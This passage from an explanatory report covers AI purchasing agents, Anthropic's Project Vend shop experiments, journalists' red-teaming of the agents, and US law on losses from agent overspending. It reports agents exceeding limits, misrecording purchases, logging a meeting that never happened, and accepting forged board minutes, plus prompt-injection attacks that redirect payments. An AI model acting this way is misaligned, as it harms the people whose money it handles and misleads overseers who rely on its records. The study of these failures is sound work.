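Small losses under a daily cap can also add up to more than a single large one. Suppose the office agent spends $300 on an average day and wastes 10% of it on inflated prices and duplicates. The firm loses $30 a day, or $7,500 over 250 working days. It lost $2,000 in the weekend attack, which somebody noticed on Monday morning. The daily $30 loss may never be noticed, because it triggers no failed payments or alerts.

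A spending cap also doesn't limit the harm a purchase can cause. An agent that buys the wrong $20 cable can stop a customer event that cost $5,000 to organise.

### Project Vend: Claude runs a small shop

In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic describes testing an agent's judgement in a real business. For about a month in 2025, its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and email its wholesaler. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, played the wholesaler and restocked the shop.

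Claudius's instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also told it not to order far more than 30 of each product, which was about what its storage could hold. This limit was sensible for crisps, but it would also have allowed an order of 30 tungsten cubes.

An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. It also gave a cube away, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius didn't take the offer. It handed out discount codes when customers pressed for them, announced it would stop after an employee questioned the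 codes, and resumed within days.

In the next phase, covered in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, and its new instructions made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

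Anthropic considers these procedures among its most effective changes, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the newer models and better tools. Customers had also begun to tire of demanding discounts. Claudius still had no way to pay on its own, so a person had to approve each purchase. The results therefore show that Claudius ran the shop better, but not that it could safely spend money without supervision.

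Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It refused over 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, which Anthropic thinks explains why it had many of the same blind spots.

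The two agents also nearly agreed to a contract for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen. At $1.65 a pound, the shop would have owed $400. A spending cap wouldn't have stopped the agents from signing, because signing moved no money. An employee stopped them by pointing out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

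### Two newsroom tests

In November 2025 Anthropic let nearly 70 journalists negotiate with Claudius and try to break the system. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that during the three-week test they talked it into ordering a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the console.

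Claudius made these purchases while it still needed a person's approval to buy anything. The reporter who approved purchases was testing how the agent would fail, so she had less reason to refuse than an office manager would. Even so, requiring approval doesn't help if the approver lets bad purchases through.

A newer version could place orders of up to $80 without approval, from a starting balance of $1,000. The balance limited the total loss, since 12 orders at the maximum would nearly use it up. But the journalists targeted its prices rather than its purchases. One of them forged minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius initially warned that the documents looked fabricated, but Seymour eventually accepted them and everything became free.

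In 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Vendo did better against forgery, rejecting a fake letter on hotel notepaper, but the number of requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time. An agent that instead forgot purchases it had made would buy things twice.

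Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that he doubts humans could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than the AI agent now does. He has an obvious interest in saying so. He also said that agents do worse when they handle many requests at once.

### What a cap or vendor list would have caught

| Mistake | Spending cap | Vendor list |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Could limit how many the shop bought | No, the wholesaler was legitimate |
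| PlayStation 5 | Yes, at $80 an order | Yes, if it listed only snack suppliers |
| Live fish and wine | Only if they cost more than the cap | Yes, if it listed only snack suppliers |
| Discounts, giveaways and zero prices | No | No |
| Invented account for customers' payments | No | No, the list covers only outgoing payments |
| Onion contract | Not when the agents signed | No |

The two rules would have been most effective against the strange purchases, which were the easiest to recognise, but would have done little to prevent the losses Claudius made by charging too little. A principal whose agent also sells things needs separate rules for income, such as a minimum price based on cost and a fixed account for customers' payments.

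A vendor list could also have prevented some good sales. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. A list of familiar snack wholesalers might have excluded both.

### Checks on the purchase itself

A firm can check more than the amount, payee and time, but each new check makes its own mistakes.

The simplest addition is to compare prices. If the software refuses any item that costs over 15% more than it did last time, a dishonest vendor can still raise the price of a $140 cartridge to $161 and then to $185.15, because the comparison price rises after each purchase. Only the $200 cap stops the third increase, to $212.92. Comparing with a price that a person has approved is better, although someone then has to update it when prices rise legitimately. The code can also compare the price of one cartridge with that of a pack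 of two, or leave out the delivery charge.

One-off goods are harder to compare. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded on behalf of employees for a week in a marketplace similar to classified ads. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. A $200 cap would rarely have blocked a deal of that size. Participants were broadly satisfied, but someone who sells a used lamp for $22 may never learn that another buyer would have paid $40.

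A firm could have another model compare the item's description with what the office asked for, which might catch a cartridge for the wrong printer. But if the product page falsely claims that the cartridge fits, the second model may accept the claim too. Seymour's record also suggests that a second copy of the same model can be a lenient supervisor. Where the firm knows the exact part number, ordinary code can compare it with the number on the product page instead.

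Software can also hold unusual orders for a person to review. Holding any repeat order for the same item within a week would stop the duplicate cartridge, but it would also stop a replacement for one that arrived broken. A rule that flags unusual orders will miss an agent that always overpays, because its overpriced orders look normal.

A manager can catch bad purchases that break no rule by checking a random sample of payments. If the manager checks 20 payments a month and 10% of all payments are bad, the chance of picking no bad ones is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If only 1% are bad, the chance is about 82%, so the manager will probably miss the problem that month. The manager also has to know the usual price to recognise an inflated one.

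### Records of the terms the agent accepted

After a bad purchase, the firm needs to know what the seller offered and what the agent accepted. PYMNTS reports that a system called the Legal Context Protocol records both, and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. For the holiday, the record might show that the airline offered a refundable fare for $250 more and that the agent chose the cheaper one. The record wouldn't get the money back by itself, but the traveller could use it to give the agent a better instruction next time.

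Kossmann also wants agents to log why they chose a supplier. These logs are useful but less reliable, because the agent may write something untrue. For example, Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made, and Claudius's notes once described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

The firm should therefore keep the shop's own documents wherever it can. In AP2, the signed checkout serves this purpose because the agent can't change it undetected. However, AP2 leaves the checkout's contents to other standards and doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the checkout. A record also covers only the terms the shop wrote down, so it won't show that another shop was cheaper.

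### Choosing the size of a cap

Anthropic says one of the industry's hardest problems is designing guardrails that cover unexpected behaviour without holding back a model's economic potential. A lower spending cap reduces the loss from misuse but blocks more legitimate purchases, as in the APEX test. A firm that uses an agent can work out part of this trade-off from its own records.

Let *N* be the number of days a year on which legitimate spending would exceed the cap, and *h* the cost of dealing with each of those days. Let *L* be the loss from a serious incident, and *p* the chance of one in a year. The expected yearly cost of a cap is then:

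*h* × *N* + *p* × *L*

Suppose each blocked day costs the firm $20 in staff time. Take *L* as the worst case in the weekend attack, which is four times a daily cap with fixed windows and no operating hours. With invented figures for *N*, the results are:

| Daily cap | Blocked days (*N*) | Cost of blocked days | Worst loss (*L*) | Total if *p* = 5% | Total if *p* = 10% | Total if *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
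| $250 | 60 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,300 | $1,400 |
| $500 | 10 | $200 | $2,000 | $300 | $400 | $600 |
| $750 | 4 | $80 | $3,000 | $230 | $380 | $680 |
| $1,000 | 1 | $20 | $4,000 | $220 | $420 | $820 |

The $250 cap is a poor choice at all three values of *p* because it interrupts the office more than once a week. The best of the other caps depends on *p*, which the firm has to guess.

The firm can handle this uncertainty by deciding first how much it can afford to lose. If a $2,000 loss would be unpleasant but a $3,000 loss would leave it unable to pay wages, it should choose the $500 cap, even though $750 is $20 a year cheaper when *p* is 10%. The manager can make payments by hand on the ten unusually expensive days.

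If a few large, predictable bills cause most of the blocked days, the firm can put those bills on separate cards and keep the general cap low.

The calculation covers only serious incidents. Lowering the daily cap from $750 to $500 would not stop an agent from wasting $30 a day, because its spending is below both caps.

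## Who bears the loss

When a firm's AI agent misspends money, American law mostly lets the shop, the card issuer, the bank and the company that supplied the agent treat the payments as the firm's own. A spending limit can bind one of these companies only if it knew about the limit and had a duty to apply it.

The rules depend on the type of payment. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit-card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes both. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wire transfers and businesses' payment orders. It is state law, but every state has adopted nearly the same text.

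### When a consumer's agent overspends

Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent her debit-card details and a $100 limit for groceries, and it spends $600. Regulation E protects her against "unauthorized" transfers. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines these as transfers that another person starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit.

The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave the card, until she notifies the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The $600 order therefore does not seem to fit, even though she authorised only $100. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer "fully liable".

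So the $600 is probably her loss. If she calls the bank at noon to withdraw the agent's permission and the agent spends another $300 at 14:00, she can dispute that $300 as unauthorised, provided she doesn't keep the groceries.

Lawyers disagree about how firmly this applies to AI. A law firm's overview on Mondaq calls the position between customer and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour. Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access counts as authorisation, and what happens if the agent violates its instructions.

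Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. The woman could therefore argue that the exclusion for people she gave the card to doesn't cover a program. But an unauthorised transfer also has to come from a "person other than the consumer", so the same argument would leave her without an unauthorised transfer to dispute. She would also lose if a court instead treated the agent as her tool, or treated the company that runs it as the organisation she gave the card to. For an agent that simply makes a mistake, the regulation's text supports the overview on Mondaq.

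Transfers caused by attacks are harder to classify. The CFPB considers a transfer unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the card or password from the consumer through fraud. That would probably cover a thief who tricks the agent into revealing a password and then uses it. If hidden text makes the agent itself send money to the thief, the consumer has a weaker case that the transfer was unauthorised, because the thief never held the password.

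### Credit cards

Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but it defines such use narrowly. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use counts as unauthorised only if the user has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Roughly, a user has apparent authority when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the user has permission, though state law settles the details. As with debit cards, a cardholder who gives someone the card is liable if that person spends beyond what the cardholder allowed, until the cardholder notifies the issuer.

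Regulation Z gives broader protection against fraud. Its interpretation covers anyone who obtained the card, or "otherwise initiated the transaction", through fraud. A cardholder could argue that the person who planted the hidden text initiated the payment, even though the agent placed the order. The issuer would presumably reply that an agent with permission to use the card made the purchase.

Credit cards also help with bad goods. If a shop won't resolve a dispute over a consumer purchase, the cardholder can generally raise the same complaint against the card issuer and withhold the unpaid amount. The purchase usually has to exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, and state law decides where an online purchase took place. The complaint must also be valid against the shop, so the cardholder probably has no claim if the agent ordered the wrong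 printer and the shop delivered what was ordered.

A card issuer that refunds a cardholder can often pass the loss on to the shop. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the issuer usually reimburses the cardholder first and can then use a chargeback to recover the money from the shop's bank, and ultimately from the shop. The shop can contest this by proving that the cardholder authorised the payment, which is difficult when the cardholder never visited the website.

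Someone whose agent pays in stablecoins has even less protection. Klungness and colleagues note that nobody has extended Regulation E's protections to payments that run entirely on cryptocurrency systems.

### Bank transfers by businesses

Regulation E doesn't protect the office in the example, because it covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The office's bank transfers fall under Article 4A, which gives more weight to a limit on file with the bank.

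A bank can charge a business for a transfer that the business authorised, or for which agency law (the law on when one party's acts bind another) makes it responsible. It can also charge for an unauthorised transfer if it used a security procedure agreed with the customer, such as a password and a code. The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (as revised in June 2026) requires that procedure to be commercially reasonable. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded customer instruction restricting which payment orders it may accept.

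A $200 limit can be such an instruction. If the bank has the limit on record and sends $450 anyway, it can't rely on the security procedure. It could still argue that agency law binds the firm, but it would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent was authorized to send $450. If that argument fails, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-204* (Public.Law) requires the bank to refund the payment with interest.

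However, the bank needn't follow an instruction that conflicts with its recorded agreement with the customer, so a standard contract that rules out custom limits could defeat the claim. The instruction must also arrive early enough for the bank to act on it, so a manager who lowers the limit at 16:59 can't count on it to stop a transfer at 17:00.

A business can sometimes avoid liability even when the bank did everything right. Under the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the business must prove that the transfer was caused neither by someone it had entrusted with payments nor by someone who got in through its systems or with information from a source it controlled. This exception will rarely help a firm if an attacker manipulated its agent. If the attacker found the bank login in the agent's files, the login came from a source the firm controlled,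 and the firm bears the loss even if it wasn't careless.

### The office agent buys a $450 monitor

Suppose the office agent pays $450 for a monitor that nobody wanted, despite a $200 limit. The firm's position depends on where the manager had set the limit and how the agent paid:

| Payment | The limit was only in the agent's instructions | The company holding the money had the limit and missed it |
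|---|---|---|
| Business credit card | The firm pays | Unclear; the firm's best claim is probably under its contract with the issuer |
| Business debit or prepaid card | The firm probably pays | Depends on the contract and the card network's rules |
| Bank transfer | The firm pays | The bank probably has to refund the payment |
| Stablecoin | The firm pays | Depends on the contract with the wallet provider |

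When the limit was only in the agent's instructions, the bank or issuer never knew about it and had no reason to refuse the payment. The firm may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on their contract. It can also try to return the monitor.

Regulation Z doesn't clearly settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds a limit that a credit-card issuer had agreed to enforce. Its protection against unauthorised use covers business cards. But under its official interpretation, a cardholder who gives someone a card is liable for that person's purchases until the issuer learns that the person may no longer use it, and a $200 limit restricts the agent's permission without ending it. The firm could argue that the limit gave the issuer notice that any single payment above $200 was unauthorised. The issuer could answer that the firm gave the agent the card and, if it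 kept the monitor, benefited from the purchase.

A contract claim is more direct, though the contract may exclude it. Stripe's warning that its spending totals can lag would weaken a claim over an unenforced daily cap. Failure to enforce a per-payment limit is harder to excuse, because the issuer only had to compare the $450 payment with the $200 limit.

Larger firms may have agreed to terms worse than the $50 cap, because an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for an organisation's employees can agree with the organisation on different liability for unauthorised use. An issuer can't use this exception against a business that clearly has fewer than ten employees. If a business with three employees ordered a card for each of its twelve AI agents, it could reasonably argue that agents aren't employees and that the $50 cap still applies.

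### Notifying the bank

Deleting the grocery agent's access in the AI company's app doesn't notify the woman's bank. If the agent still has her card number and makes another purchase, she may be liable for it.

Regulation E treats a customer's notice to the bank as effective even outside business hours, although it doesn't require banks to answer the phone around the clock. Under Regulation Z, a cardholder can report possible unauthorised use by phone, in writing or in person. The report counts once the cardholder has taken reasonable steps to inform the issuer, even if no particular employee receives it. Anyone who discovers a problem on a Saturday should report it that day and keep a record of the time.

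The bank also has to be able to act on the notice. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out that a bank's systems can't distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer. A bank told to stop the agent therefore can't refuse only the agent's payments. The article suggests that banks record which agent the customer means and be ready to replace passwords and reset registered devices.

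Some banks' contracts make customers responsible for transactions by their AI agents. Under Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026, the customer authorises every transaction an AI agent starts. JPMorgan Chase's terms from 1 January 2027 treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. When a consumer's agent overspends, these clauses add little to Regulation E. A bank would have a much weaker case if it applied one to payments made after the customer had withdrawn permission.

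### Card-network rules and cover for mistakes

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on agent payments, according to an overview on Mondaq. Visa requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to register with the network and verify each user's instructions. These companies must also apply controls that match what the user delegated and keep records of the transactions. If a user sets a $200 limit, the agent's provider must therefore enforce it.

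A provider that follows the card networks' rules will probably avoid network fines, but a customer could still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority. The networks' "zero liability" promises cover unauthorised transactions, so a customer who relies on one faces the same argument about whether the agent had authority.

As of November 2026, American Express is the only credit-card provider to cover incorrect AI purchases, according to Kiplinger. Before relying on this cover, a firm should check whether it includes business cards, agents from any company, and bad purchases that stayed within the agent's spending limits. Kiplinger also suggests giving the agent a separate bank account with a small balance. If the account has no overdraft, this limits the loss, whoever is liable.

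### What a signed mandate proves

An AP2 mandate, the signed record of what an agent may buy, can help settle some of these disputes. Suppose the manager signed a $200 limit for one toner cartridge:

- If the agent presented a $450 payment and the wallet provider approved it, the mandate is strong evidence that the provider missed the limit.
- If the agent paid $195 for a poor cartridge that met the description, the mandate helps the shop and the provider, because it shows that the manager approved such a purchase.
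- If the agent skipped AP2 and paid $450 with an ordinary card number, the mandate shows that a limit existed, but not that the shop or the card issuer knew about it.

A mandate doesn't determine who must pay. In the first case, the firm would still need a contract or a law that made the provider responsible for its mistake. Klungness and colleagues note that courts and regulators have not yet tested this kind of record.

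Companies can also each keep accurate records that aren't linked to one another. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has a valid order, the payment company has a valid charge and the AI company has the instruction not to buy, but nothing links the charge to that instruction. Luitel proposes a signed record of the task's limits, which every company would check before acting.

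The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep records of their actions as they happen. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the companies involved.

Even a complete record won't contain a condition that nobody thought to state. The overview on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every requirement, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The airline sold what the agent ordered, so the dispute would probably be between the passenger and the agent's provider. The outcome would depend on what the passenger asked for and how the agent interpreted it. A firm can prepare for such a dispute by securing access to the agent's logs in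 its contract with the provider, which is one of the points for company lawyers in Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*.

### What each side wants

JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup prohibit outside AI agents from logging in as the customer, and Charles Schwab says it blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money. JPMorgan also blocks agents that pay with a customer's card number, but agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*.

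The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argues that a successful prompt injection could empty an account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The banks also have a commercial reason for caution, because agents could move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. One estimate in the National Law Review is that this might cost banks $47 billion a year.

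Six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, took a softer position in September 2026. They want agent shopping to grow but called the current allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). They also complained that disputes leave out some of the companies involved. Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026) reports that one of their proposals would require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a purchase.

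Merchants worry about paying for choices they didn't make. Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*. An overview on Mondaq warns that customers who simply dislike a purchase may claim they never accepted it. A large retailer can make the agent's provider cover such losses by contract, but a small shop probably can't.

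Consumers told the six banks that they didn't know whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong. In a separate PYMNTS survey, only 24% of respondents were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

At a panel during the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Hill (2026) reports in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* that a senior New York enforcement attorney warned a banking event that week that an agent's terms of service might not fully protect its makers, and suggested that consumers could bring product liability claims. Both statements are opinions about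 how the law should or might develop, and neither binds a court.

Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, said at an Indian conference that customers could be responsible for a loss if they failed to set proper safeguards (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*). He said the regulated company behind the agent could bear the loss if the customer gave clear consent and the agent went outside it.

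Kamdar's rule gives each side a reason to be careful, but the customer still bears the loss from every bad purchase within the limits. A provider could cover those losses too, at a cost that depends on how well it can tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind. Suppose purchases average $100 and the agent gets one in 1,000 completely wrong. Refunding those would cost an average of 10 cents per purchase. If customers also claimed refunds on another 2% of purchases because they regretted them, and the provider couldn't tell the difference, the average cost would rise to $2.10 per purchase.
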